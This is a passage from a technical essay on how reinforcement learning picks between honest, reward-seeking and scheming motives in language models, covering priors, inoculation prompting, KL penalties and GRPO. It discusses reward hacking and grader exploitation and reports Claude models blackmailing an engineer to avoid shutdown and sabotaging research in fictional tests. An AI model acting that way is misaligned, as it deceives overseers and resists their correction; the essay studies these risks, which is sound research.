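If the grader is wrong on 2% of tasks, checking raises the average score only when the penalty for it is below 0.006 points. If the penalty is 0.01, the grader has to be wrong on more than 3.3% of tasks for checking to help. *Physics of RL* sets such penalties aside. A commenter on the essay argued, on the other side, that learning a separate skill for every environment is harder than learning one general skill, so training might favor the general skill if both reach the same score. Reward-seeking would lose that advantage, the commenter added, if it worked only on top of the separate skills.

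When two motives score nearly the same, training may also just take longer to favor the better one. Geodesic simulates a model that can either work faithfully, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, or "hack", which always gets the reward without doing the task. If hacking starts out rare enough, the model first learns to work faithfully, but switches to hacking with enough further training. Without sampling noise, the simulated model always ends up with the highest-scoring behavior.

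This is a serious problem for the near-tie reply if real training lasts long enough. But the gap in the simulation is 0.2, more than 30 times the 0.006 in the worked example. The simulation also has only one task, so a model can't make exceptions for some tasks. A model that worked faithfully on the 80% of tasks it could solve and hacked only the rest would earn full reward too.

The near-tie reply also doesn't favor honesty in particular. If training can't remove an honest motive with a gap of 0.006, it can't remove other motives with gaps that small either, including many that nobody wants. Carlsmith therefore considers it wishful thinking to count on slack to produce an aligned model. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise treat a motive's score as important evidence, but they say we should combine it with the motive's prior instead of simply predicting whichever motive scored best.

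## The case that starting tendencies and learning history decide

On the third view, when several motives score equally well, which one a model ends up with depends on its tendencies before reinforcement learning began and on what it happened to learn first. A stronger version holds that these factors can also outweigh differences in score, so even a long training run may never produce the best-scoring motive.

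### Reward strengthens what a model already does

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* is about "reward optimizers", agents that earn a lot of reward and would reliably choose it over finishing the task if they could have only one. Turner doubts that reinforcement learning will usually produce them, because reward can change a network without making the agent want reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to the act, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot may work out that the button changes its network. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button. Thoughts about getting the button pressed have never led to a rewarded act, so training has never strengthened them. A robot that cares about clearing trash also has a reason to leave the button alone, because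 it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

One objection is that the robot might have thought about reward from the start and put trash away because that would be rewarded. Turner replies that a robot in a blue room might just as well have put trash away because that would lead to the wall being blue, and asks why we should expect either thought.

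The argument depends on the update using only outputs the model actually produced. Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms always find the best possible behavior, but Turner points out that the proofs don't cover an agent that leaves most actions untried. If they covered people, anyone would eventually cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug they had never taken. Suppose a trick for fooling the grader has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any attempt, nothing else in training changes that chance, and training consists of 100,000 attempts. The chance that the trick never appears is about 90%, and in that case its reward has no effect, however large. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models never try certain tricks that would have been rewarded, and so finish training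 without them.

Turner limits the argument to a family of algorithms that adjust the network directly from the rewards its actions earn, including those commonly used on language models. Turner originally wrote that reward always reinforces the computation that came before it, but later corrected this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which shapes the agent's thinking over time.

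Two of Turner's concessions matter more for varied training. The first is that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward more often than any specialized skill, which is the same advantage that Mallen and Shlegeris see in general motives. Turner replies, as with the red goal, that such training selects just as hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. The second is that Turner had not yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on a lot of text about reward, so it could produce thoughts about reward early on, and by Turner's reasoning training could then strengthen them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability of such thoughts.

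### A head start grows

Starting tendencies can also matter among behaviors that the model does try. In Geodesic's toy model, an AI chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Each action has a number attached to it, and raising that number makes the action more likely. Training changes the numbers like this:

change in an action's number ∝ probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

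The two good actions earn the same reward, so whichever is already more likely gets the bigger boost. Suppose the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 20%, 10% and 70%. The average reward is then 0.3, so the first action's number goes up by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the second's by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. After one step of that size, the probabilities of the two good actions are about 25% and 12%. The first was twice as likely as the second and is now about 2.1 times as likely. Geodesic calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect and proves that, without sampling noise, the ratio keeps rising. Eventually the first action crowds out the second, even though both earn the same reward.

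Real training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled outputs, so chance affects each update. Geodesic simulated this too, with the two good actions equally likely at the start. Some runs ended up favoring one action and some the other, depending on which was sampled more often in the first few steps. The runs differed less when each update used more samples and changed the model less.

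Geodesic then replaced the actions with three motives. One usually leads to failure at the task. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, lead to success equally often in training but to different behavior in new situations. Geodesic varied how common the aligned and misaligned motives were at the start. The success rate rose identically in every run, so a developer watching the reward would have seen no difference. In new situations, only the model that had started out more aligned than misaligned behaved well.

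This is good support for the claim that starting tendencies decide exact ties. It supports the stronger version less, because in Geodesic's simulation of faithful work and hacking, a favorable start only delayed the higher-scoring behavior. With sampling noise, even the delay was unreliable, since some runs found hacking early and learned it from starting points where the noise-free version had avoided it. The stronger version holds only if the higher-scoring behavior is so rare that the model never tries it, as in Turner's argument. Geodesic also cautions that the toy model doesn't prove that language models learn this way.

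### Where the head start comes from

Mallen and Shlegeris use "implicit priors" to mean influences on a model's motives other than how well those motives score. One is pretraining, which still seems to shape much of what current models do after reinforcement learning. They expect its influence to shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning.

A preference for simplicity may also favor reward-seeking and scheming over kludges, because a single general motive may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of narrow ones. If training lands on high-scoring goals more or less at random, the number of possible goals may favor scheming, since a huge variety of long-term goals would each give a model a reason to scheme. A preference for faster computation may instead favor kludges. The motive that developers intended could also start with an advantage, because they describe it to the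 model explicitly and human writing contains many examples of it.

These influences can favor different motives, and the essay doesn't quantify them. It recommends treating the outcome like a draw from a posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on evidence. A high score counts as evidence for a motive, but the motive whose probability rises most may not end up the most likely. Suppose that taking scores into account raises the probability of reward-seeking from 1% to 10% and lowers that of honesty from 60% to 50%. Honesty is still five times as likely, but a developer who deployed the model on that basis would be taking a 10% chance of deploying a reward-seeker and a 40% chance of deploying a model with some other motive.

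More training weakens some priors but not others. Strong enough pressure to score well eventually overrides the influence of pretraining. But if a schemer only pursues reward during training, the parts of the network that would make it act differently later never get used, so they may decay and leave an ordinary reward-seeker. More training of the same kind doesn't counteract this.

The order of events may matter too. A model might try a crude trick early in training, get caught a few times, and never try anything similar again, even though a subtler version would have scored higher. Mallen and Shlegeris find this kind of history-dependence somewhat plausible. They say that if it is widespread, their method of judging motives by how well those motives score won't be much use for predicting what training produces.

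### How sticky early goals are

A model may pick up a goal early in training and only later understand the training process well enough to see that it could score better by aiming at whatever is rewarded. Evan Hubinger's *Sticky goals* (2022) describes two ways training could then improve the model's score. Training could make the existing goal long-term, so that the model becomes a schemer and pursues reward as a means to that goal, or it could replace the goal with the training objective itself. The "stickier" early goals are, the more likely the first outcome is. Hubinger considered it quite unclear which would happen.

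Hubinger expected the answer to depend on how complex the training objective is. Stretching an existing goal should be about equally hard whatever training rewards, but building the objective into the network as a goal should get harder as the objective gets more complex. With a complex enough objective, training would produce a schemer almost regardless of how sticky goals are. A commenter objected that a schemer also has to know the objective, or it couldn't score well. The reply was that a schemer can work out the objective while it runs and doesn't need it stored in its weights as a goal.

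To measure stickiness, Hubinger proposed an experiment in the video game Minecraft:

1. Train an agent to build houses out of diamonds in one particular area.
2. Lock it out of that area and reward it only for collecting diamonds.
3. Stop giving rewards, let it do whatever it likes, and see whether it goes back to building houses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If the agent builds houses, its old goal has survived, and it may have been collecting diamonds for the sake of houses. If it keeps collecting diamonds, training has probably replaced the goal. Hubinger suggested a similar test for language models, in which a model would first learn to imitate users of the forum 4chan and then learn to write comments that pass as normal in a politics forum on Reddit. The test would check whether the model had become a typical Reddit user or a 4chan user posting on Reddit.

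One commenter offered to bet 10 to 1 that the Minecraft agent would mostly not build houses, because it wouldn't be good at pursuing one thing for the sake of another and so couldn't use the new task to serve its old goal. If so, a negative result would be weak evidence about more capable models. Another commenter wanted separate evidence that the training methods could carry over anything at all, such as a skill. Without it, the experiment couldn't show whether goals in particular fail to carry over or whether nothing does. Hubinger basically agreed with both but still thought such experiments were worth running.

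### Shaping the motive without lowering the score

If starting tendencies decide between tied motives, developers can try to influence them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes what a model tries during reinforcement learning from why it tries it. Reward constrains the motive much less than the behavior. Developers might therefore be able to steer a model's motives without keeping it away from high-reward behavior, and training would be less likely to undo their work. The essay leaves open how well this would hold up under heavy reinforcement learning. A model might learn to rationalize, still describing its intentions as good while something else drives its behavior.

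Inoculation prompting is one method of this kind. It changes the training instructions to match what earns reward, including the wrong answers that faulty tests reward. Following instructions then earns as much reward as pursuing reward directly, so the model's existing habit of following instructions can determine which motive it ends up with. In normal use the instructions no longer ask for those wrong answers, so the model should stop giving them.

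Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In one experiment, every example was a program written only to pass the one test shown. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training. The method also worked in three other settings, where the examples taught models to rely on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, to agree with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and to write abusive replies.

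Prompts that drew out the bad behavior before training tended to work best. A natural explanation is that training had less to change. But small differences in wording could matter a lot. In the mathematics setting, telling the model to "respond" as if the user's solution was correct worked much worse than telling it to "behave" as if it was.

Even after inoculation, a cue can still trigger the bad behavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which on its own tends to make a model misbehave far beyond programming. During training, they told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Doing this reduces misbehavior on ordinary questions, but the misbehavior came back when they told the trained model that it was a direct, honest assistant. The original GPT-4.1 didn't misbehave when told the same thing. Tan and colleagues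 (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, likewise found that telling a similar model it writes *secure* code could trigger the misbehavior.

The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When the examples came from another model, repeating that prompt later produced misaligned answers to other questions about 22% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written the examples itself, the rate fell to about 12%, and similar but innocent prompts no longer had any effect. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit in the same way from training on its own answers.

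### Teaching a model reasons

Developers can also work on the prior directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude 4 models from misbehaving in fictional tests, where they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training was ordinary chat, but in these tests the model worked on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

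They gave Sonnet 4 further training on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime):

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in situations like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
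| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last result is the most surprising because those examples look quite unlike the tests. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They still worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why.

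In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements survived later reinforcement learning in a smaller model, but that training rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit graders in training that rewards doing so. Their results show that developers can change what a model does where training hasn't settled its behavior, but not that the new values would persist where acting on them lowers the model's reward.

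### Whether less slack would be better

Slack gives starting tendencies more influence, so a developer who has instilled good ones might want a lot of it. Carlsmith leans toward less slack, to be more certain of the result. Carlsmith's worry about wishful thinking applies to people who accept that graders will sometimes reward dishonesty but hope the model turns out honest anyway, because being less sure about a model's goals is no reason to expect the goals we want.

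Value training is a partial answer, since it gives developers a reason to expect one kind of shortfall rather than another. Reducing slack also gives less certainty than it may seem to, because exact ties remain, and it works against honesty wherever the grader makes exploitable mistakes. Inoculation prompting has the advantage of not needing slack, so where it works, the intended motive can survive even strict training.

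Even without such measures, slack might favor honesty if honesty is an especially simple or natural policy. Cotra calls this idea brittle. Carlsmith mentions it as a possible answer, and notes that some people plausibly settle on "just be honest" even though honesty doesn't always benefit them. But he is wary of wishful thinking here as well, and simplicity could also favor other policies. "Get as much reward as possible" is a short rule too, and Mallen and Shlegeris count simplicity as a point in favor of both reward-seeking and scheming.

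## How large a reward gap must be to matter

In the example of a grader that is wrong on 2% of tasks, an honest model scored 0.006 points below a reward-seeker on average, and 0.3 below it on the misgraded tasks. Whether gaps of this size affect what a model learns in reinforcement learning depends on how firmly training holds the model to its starting behavior, how long it runs, how noisy the rewards are and how it rescales them. We can work out each effect in a simple case, using illustrative settings rather than those of a particular training run.

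The calculations treat a model as a mixture of fixed motives and assume that training changes only how often each motive drives the output. A real model can behave this way, at least if researchers build it to. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though these were the same questions with a different label. Bob earned nothing on A questions, so the reward gap was very large, and the experiment provides little evidence about motives that earn nearly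 equal rewards.

### The price of leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually doesn't maximize reward alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the usual objective as

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one. It is the average of ln(current probability ÷ starting probability) over the outputs the current model produces. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift.

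Suppose training has found the best possible trade-off. Moving a little probability from one output to another can't then improve the objective, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every output. For an output *y*, that worth is

reward(*y*) − β × [ln(current probability of *y* ÷ starting probability of *y*) + 1]

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for the current probability gives

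final probability of *y* ∝ starting probability of *y* × exp(reward(*y*) / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the starting model "exponentially tilted" by reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from software that checks answers.

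To get from outputs to motives, we add up the probabilities of all the outputs that a motive produces. If all of motive A's outputs earn one reward, and all of motive B's earn a reward that is lower by Δ, then

final odds of A against B = starting odds × exp(Δ / β)

Suppose β is 0.05 and rewards run from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.006 multiplies the odds by exp(0.12), or about 1.13, and a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by exp(6), or about 403. If reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 999, the smaller gap raises its share of outputs from 0.1% to 0.11%, and the larger gap raises it to about 29%. Reward-seeking would need a gap of 0.05 × ln(999), or about 0.35, to match the other motive's share.

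These results depend heavily on β:

| β | Effect of a 0.006 gap on the odds | Effect of a 0.3 gap on the odds | Gap needed to draw level from 1 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.06 | × 20 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | × 1.13 | × 403 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | × 1.8 | × 10 trillion | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | × 403 | beyond any practical limit | 0.007 |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, Mallen and Shlegeris's advice to treat the outcome of training like a posterior is literally correct. Two motives that earn exactly the same reward keep their starting odds, because a gap of zero multiplies those odds by exp(0), which is 1. But in Geodesic's toy model, which has no drift penalty, the more common of two tied motives keeps gaining on the other.

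Which of the two gaps belongs in the formula depends on how often a change of motive alters the model's output, because the penalty depends only on what the model writes. On the 98% of tasks that the grader judges correctly, an honest model and a reward-seeker may write exactly the same thing, so switching motives causes no drift and adds no penalty. All the drift then comes from the misgraded tasks, where the gap is 0.3, and the odds of reward-seeking can rise by a factor of 403 even if the model has to adopt the same motive everywhere. The factor of 1.13 applies if the motive shows in every output, for instance because a reward-seeker writes out its thoughts about the grader before answering. The model is then penalized for drift on all its tasks but gains reward on only 2% of them. A drift penalty therefore does much less to prevent a change of motive that doesn't show in the text.

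The formula for motives also assumes that all of a motive's outputs get the same reward. If they don't, training favors the more variable of two motives with the same average reward. Suppose one motive's outputs always get a reward of 0.5, while half of another's get 1 and half get 0. At β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the variable motive by about 11,000, because it can keep that motive's good outputs and drop the bad ones.

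All of this describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. The model may be unable to represent the ideal mixture, or training may stop before the model reaches it. Developers can also omit the penalty, and it is unclear how many recent large training runs still use it. Korbak and colleagues note that without the penalty, the best policy gives probability only to the highest-scoring outputs. In the long run, even a gap of 0.006 would then be decisive.

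### How long the long run is

Barzdukas and colleagues prove a version of this for mixtures of fixed policies. If the policies' average rewards differ at all, gradient ascent eventually drives the share of every policy with less than the highest average toward zero. Their proof doesn't establish how long this takes, which depends heavily on the update rule.

Let *p* be the share of outputs that come from the better-scoring motive. One rule, natural policy gradient, increases the log-odds of that motive, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), at a constant rate of Δ. If *p* starts at 0.001 and Δ is 0.006, it reaches one half after

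ln(999) / 0.006 ≈ 1,150 time units

A time unit is the amount of training over which the step sizes add up to 1, so with steps of 0.01, one time unit is 100 updates.

Plain gradient ascent on the log-odds is much slower, because they grow at a rate of only Δ × *p* × (1 − *p*). Reaching one half then takes

(2 × ln(999) + 999 − 1/999) / 0.006 ≈ 169,000 time units

The difference arises because plain gradient ascent changes a parameter in proportion to its effect on average reward. When the two motives are equally common, raising the log-odds of the better motive by 0.1 shifts about 2.5% of outputs to it. When the better motive drives only one output in 1,000, the same change shifts about 0.01% of outputs, so average reward barely changes and the update is tiny. Natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the model's outputs, which cancels the factor *p* × (1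 − *p*), where *p* is the share of outputs the better motive drives.

Plain gradient ascent uses nearly half of its 169,000 units to raise the share from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the better motive starts at only one output in a million, natural policy gradient needs twice as many units (about 2,300), while plain gradient ascent needs roughly a thousand times as many (about 167 million).

The speed also depends on how the model is parameterized. Barzdukas and colleagues give each policy its own adjustable number instead of using a single number for the log-odds. With two motives, this doubles the growth rate to 2 × Δ × *p* × (1 − *p*) and cuts the time to about 84,000 units, although the motives and their rewards are unchanged. A real network is more complicated than either version because each weight affects many outputs at once.

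*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, in simple cases, the faster rule, natural policy gradient, is identical to a classical algorithm that repeatedly multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends on how well that option does. Barzdukas and colleagues show that natural policy gradient also reproduces the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of competing types change under natural selection. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this connection to build an update rule for neural networks.

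Competition from a third option can slow plain gradient ascent further. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), one inferior option started with 94% of the probability, and the best option and a second inferior option shared the rest. When the best option started at 5% and the second inferior option at 1%, training came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When those two shares were swapped, training first moved toward the second inferior option and took more than 7,000 steps to escape. Anyone who stopped that run after 1,000 steps would have found a model with a lower-scoring behavior and might have attributed this to slack.

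Under plain gradient ascent, the choice between the average gap and the local gap doesn't affect these times. A parameter that controls behavior only on the misgraded 2% of tasks has a gap of 0.3 there and gets no gradient from the other tasks, so its average gradient is the same as if the gap were 0.006 everywhere. Natural policy gradient takes larger steps to compensate for the small number of outputs the parameter affects. The log-odds on the misgraded tasks then grow at the local rate of 0.3, and a share of 0.001 on those tasks reaches one half in about 23 time units instead of 1,150. The two gaps also differ in how easily random variation can obscure them.

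### How many episodes it takes to see the gap

Rewards vary from one episode to the next, so a motive can look better or worse than it is. Suppose we have *n* episodes from each of two motives, and that rewards have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two average rewards then has a standard error of σ × √(2/*n*). A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference once it is at least two standard errors, which requires

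*n* ≈ 8σ² / Δ² episodes per motive

If the reward's standard deviation is 0.5, a gap of 0.006 takes about 56,000 episodes per motive to distinguish from noise, and a gap of 0.3 takes about 22. A pass/fail reward reaches this standard deviation, its maximum, when the model passes half the time. If the model passes 90% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the smaller gap takes about 20,000 episodes.

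Gradient ascent adds up small updates from the start, even before the gap is statistically significant. The formula still gives a rough idea of when the gap starts to outweigh chance, because the total effect of a real gap grows in proportion to *n*, and that of noise only in proportion to √*n*.

A reward gap takes longer to detect when one of the motives is rare. If a motive drives only one output in 1,000, training soon yields a very good estimate of the common motive's average reward, which halves the number of episodes needed from the rare motive. But collecting about 28,000 such episodes still takes about 28 million attempts.

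A model that can recognize the misgraded tasks in advance needs about 22 episodes of each motive on those tasks to detect the grading errors. Those tasks make up 2% of training, so this takes about 1,100 episodes of each motive overall, one-fiftieth of the number needed to detect the same errors in the average score. Noise therefore makes it easier to learn an exception for faulty tests than to replace honesty with a general reward-seeking motive.

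Early luck can also have lasting effects, as it did in Geodesic's simulations. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyzes a simple learner that repeatedly chooses among options with noisy rewards. In the most troublesome case, two options are nearly equal and all the others are much worse. As the learner abandons the bad options, the two good ones become more likely, but at different rates. Unless the learning rate is very small, chance leaves one of them with nearly all the probability by the time the bad options have become negligible, and it may be the slightly worse one.

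Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Lattimore finds that the learning rate must be below about Δ² to prevent this. With only two options, a rate just below Δ is enough. For a gap of 0.006, these limits are 0.000036 and 0.006, so a learning rate of 0.001 would be safe with two options but far too high with many. For a gap of 0.3, the limits are 0.09 and 0.3, so the same rate would be safe with either. The proof uses a smooth approximation to training. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) shows that a similarly small rate is sufficient for ordinary step-by-step training, and Lattimore expects that a much larger one wouldn't be.

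A language model has a vast number of possible outputs, most of them bad, so the case with many options seems more relevant. Real networks differ from Lattimore's learner in too many ways for us to apply these limits directly. Still, the result shows how training could favor a motive that scores slightly lower than another, even when the total number of episodes is more than enough to distinguish the two.

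### The comparison with nearly neutral evolution

Biologists have studied a similar contest between selection and chance. According to the nearly neutral theory, which the geneticist Tomoko Ohta proposed in 1973, many mutations are slightly harmful but spread anyway, because natural selection can't reliably remove them from small populations. Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, gives the chance that a single new mutation with advantage *s* eventually takes over a population of *N* breeding adults:

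chance of taking over = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

In a population of 10,000, a mutation with no effect takes over 0.005% of the time. An advantage of 0.00001 raises this only to about 0.006%, and an equal disadvantage lowers it to about 0.004%. An advantage of 0.001 raises it to 0.2%, while a mutation with an equal disadvantage practically never takes over. Kimura treats a mutation as effectively neutral when 4*Ns* is far below 1, where *N* is the number of adults and *s* is the size of the advantage or disadvantage. He says that selection dominates once *Ns* reaches about 2, which for 10,000 adults means an advantage of 0.0002.

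The threshold therefore varies between species. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a textbook chapter, effective population sizes range from about 10,000 to a billion, so some mutations that selection can remove from one species can spread by chance in another. In laboratory experiments that let only one or two individuals reproduce in each generation, selection can't remove even mutations that lower fitness by almost 25%.

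In reinforcement learning, larger batches and smaller steps reduce the role of chance, much as a larger population does in evolution. By this analogy, an honest motive with a reward gap of 0.006 could survive by chance, as a slightly harmful mutation can.

Two other findings from biology likely have counterparts in training. In populations that reproduce without sex, a successful mutation carries along the other mutations in the same genome, including harmful ones. A motive might similarly spread because it happened to be active when the model discovered a useful technique. And when a mutation's advantage fluctuates a lot around a small average, *Fixation probability of a mutant influenced by random fluctuation of selection intensity* finds that it behaves much like a neutral one, even if selection is against it on average. A motive that gains 0.3 on 51% of tasks and loses 0.3 on the other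 49% has an average advantage of 0.006, which is much harder to detect than a steady advantage of the same size.

The comparison fails in several ways. When a mutation takes over a population, the alternative is gone until it arises again by mutation. In the simple learners discussed here, a losing option always keeps some probability, so training can in principle return to it. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that policy gradient eventually finds the best option at any constant learning rate. For the paper's test problem, with four options and a reward gap of 0.15, earlier theory guaranteed this only for learning rates below about 0.00007. Higher rates can cause a long plateau, because the learner quickly puts nearly all its probability on one option and the updates then become tiny. If a real run ends during the plateau, the practical result is much the same as a takeover.

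The thresholds also scale differently. Removing a disadvantage one-tenth as large takes a population ten times as large in evolution, but a learning rate one-hundredth as large for Lattimore's learner with many options. Plain gradient ascent also holds back rare motives much more than natural selection holds back rare mutations, because it multiplies the growth rate by *p* × (1 − *p*). A mutation's advantage is determined by how many descendants its carriers leave, whereas the size of a reward gap depends partly on how the training algorithm scales rewards.

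### When training rescales the rewards

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a popular algorithm that has a model attempt each task several times. It then gives each attempt an "advantage", which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation can erase the difference between a large gap and a small one. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, considers a group of eight attempts in which seven earn the same reward and one earns more. The better attempt gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whatever the size of the gap. A lead of 0.006 therefore produces the same update as a lead of 1, although implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation, which limits this effect for extremely small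 gaps. In a group of two, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), normalization keeps only the sign of the difference.

Normalizing rewards within a group can speed up training when two motives earn nearly the same reward, but it doesn't make the better motive easier to identify, because it enlarges noise along with real differences. If the rewards in a group differ only by chance, the model still gets a full-sized update in a random direction.

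Normalization enlarges the gap less when rewards are pass/fail. A gap of 0.006 then means that one motive passes slightly more often, and any two rewards that differ within a group still differ by a whole point. For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that normalization changes the update's strength from *p*(1 − *p*) to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* here is the model's pass rate on the task. This makes the update roughly twice as large when the model passes half the time and about ten times as large when it passes 99% of the time. Small groups limit this increase. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the maximum at about 3 times for groups of 8 and up to 10 times for groups of 64 to 128.

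*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that GRPO puts too much weight on tasks where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, such as a 7-to-1 split. That is correct, but the distortion is small for groups of 8. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that GRPO's divisor is only about a third smaller for a 7-to-1 split than for an even one.

Normalization can also change which motive wins. Suppose that thinking about the grader costs a reward-seeker 0.001 points on every accurately graded task and gains it 0.3 on every misgraded one. It comes out ahead on average:

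0.02 × 0.3 − 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.005

But if nothing else varies within a group, GRPO treats a difference of 0.001 the same as a difference of 0.3. In groups that contain both motives, training then favors honesty on 98 tasks in 100 and favors reward-seeking just as strongly on the other two. If the model has to use the same motive on every task, training will push it toward honesty, even though honesty has the lower average reward. Step 3 of the argument from variety, that training favors whatever does best, would hold here only if "best" means best by the rescaled rewards.

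There is some evidence, from a test of answers rather than motives, that trained models respond to normalization as the mathematics predicts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, under which training should settle on a mix of two answers. In its calculations, normalization shifted the mix by up to 0.19, and 9-billion-parameter models trained with groups of four and eight ended up within 0.01 of the predictions.

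Normalization also weakens the drift penalty if β stays the same. If the standard deviation stays near 0.3, dividing rewards by it has about the same effect as cutting β from 0.05 to 0.015. A gap of 0.006 would then multiply the odds by about 1.5 instead of 1.13. Developers can avoid these effects by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

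### One run, several thresholds

The limits from drift, time and noise can differ widely even within the same run. In one hypothetical run, a million updates with one episode each and a step size of 0.01 add up to 10,000 time units. The better-scoring motive starts at one output in 1,000, so it would supply about 1,000 episodes if its share stayed there. Rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the run doesn't normalize them.

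| What limits training | Calculation | Smallest gap that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty with β = 0.05 | 0.05 × ln(999) | 0.35 |
| Time, if log-odds grow at rate Δ | ln(999) / 10,000 | 0.0007 |
| Time, under plain gradient ascent on the log-odds | 1,013 / 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Noise | 2 × 0.5 / √1,000 | 0.03 |

Drift, time and noise can each set a minimum for the reward gap, and the largest minimum that applies is the one that counts. For drift and time, the minimum is the gap that lets the rare but better motive catch up. For noise, it is the gap that would stand out from chance. With the drift penalty, the minimum is about 0.35. Without the penalty, it is about 0.10 under plain gradient ascent and about 0.03 under the faster rule, where time is hardly a constraint and noise sets the limit. A gap of 0.006 is too small in all three cases, but it could matter in a run 100 times as long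 with the faster rule and no penalty.

So there is no single size at which a reward gap begins to matter. The threshold depends on:

- the strength of the drift penalty, and whether the motives lead to different text on tasks where they score the same
- how common the better motive is at the start
- the length of training, the update rule and the learning rate
- the noise in the rewards and the number of episodes
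- the number of competing behaviors
- whether the algorithm rescales rewards
- whether the gap is spread over all tasks or concentrated on a few that the model can recognize

Two developers could use the same tasks and the same graders and still end up with models that have different motives.

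## How large a loss gap must be to matter for a predictor

Carlsmith guessed, as a first impression and without a calculation, that pretraining leaves less slack than reinforcement learning. An obvious reason to believe this is that pretraining scores the model on every token, over trillions of tokens, while in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens and get back a single number. Pretraining also has no penalty for drifting from an earlier model.

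### Evidence from every token

Suppose two fixed predictors read the same text, and A's average loss is lower than B's by Δ nats per token. Because each loss is minus a log probability, the losses over *n* tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so A has given the text a probability exp(*n*Δ) times as high as B has. An ideal learner that followed Bayes' rule would shift its odds by the same factor:

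final odds of A against B = starting odds × exp(*n*Δ)

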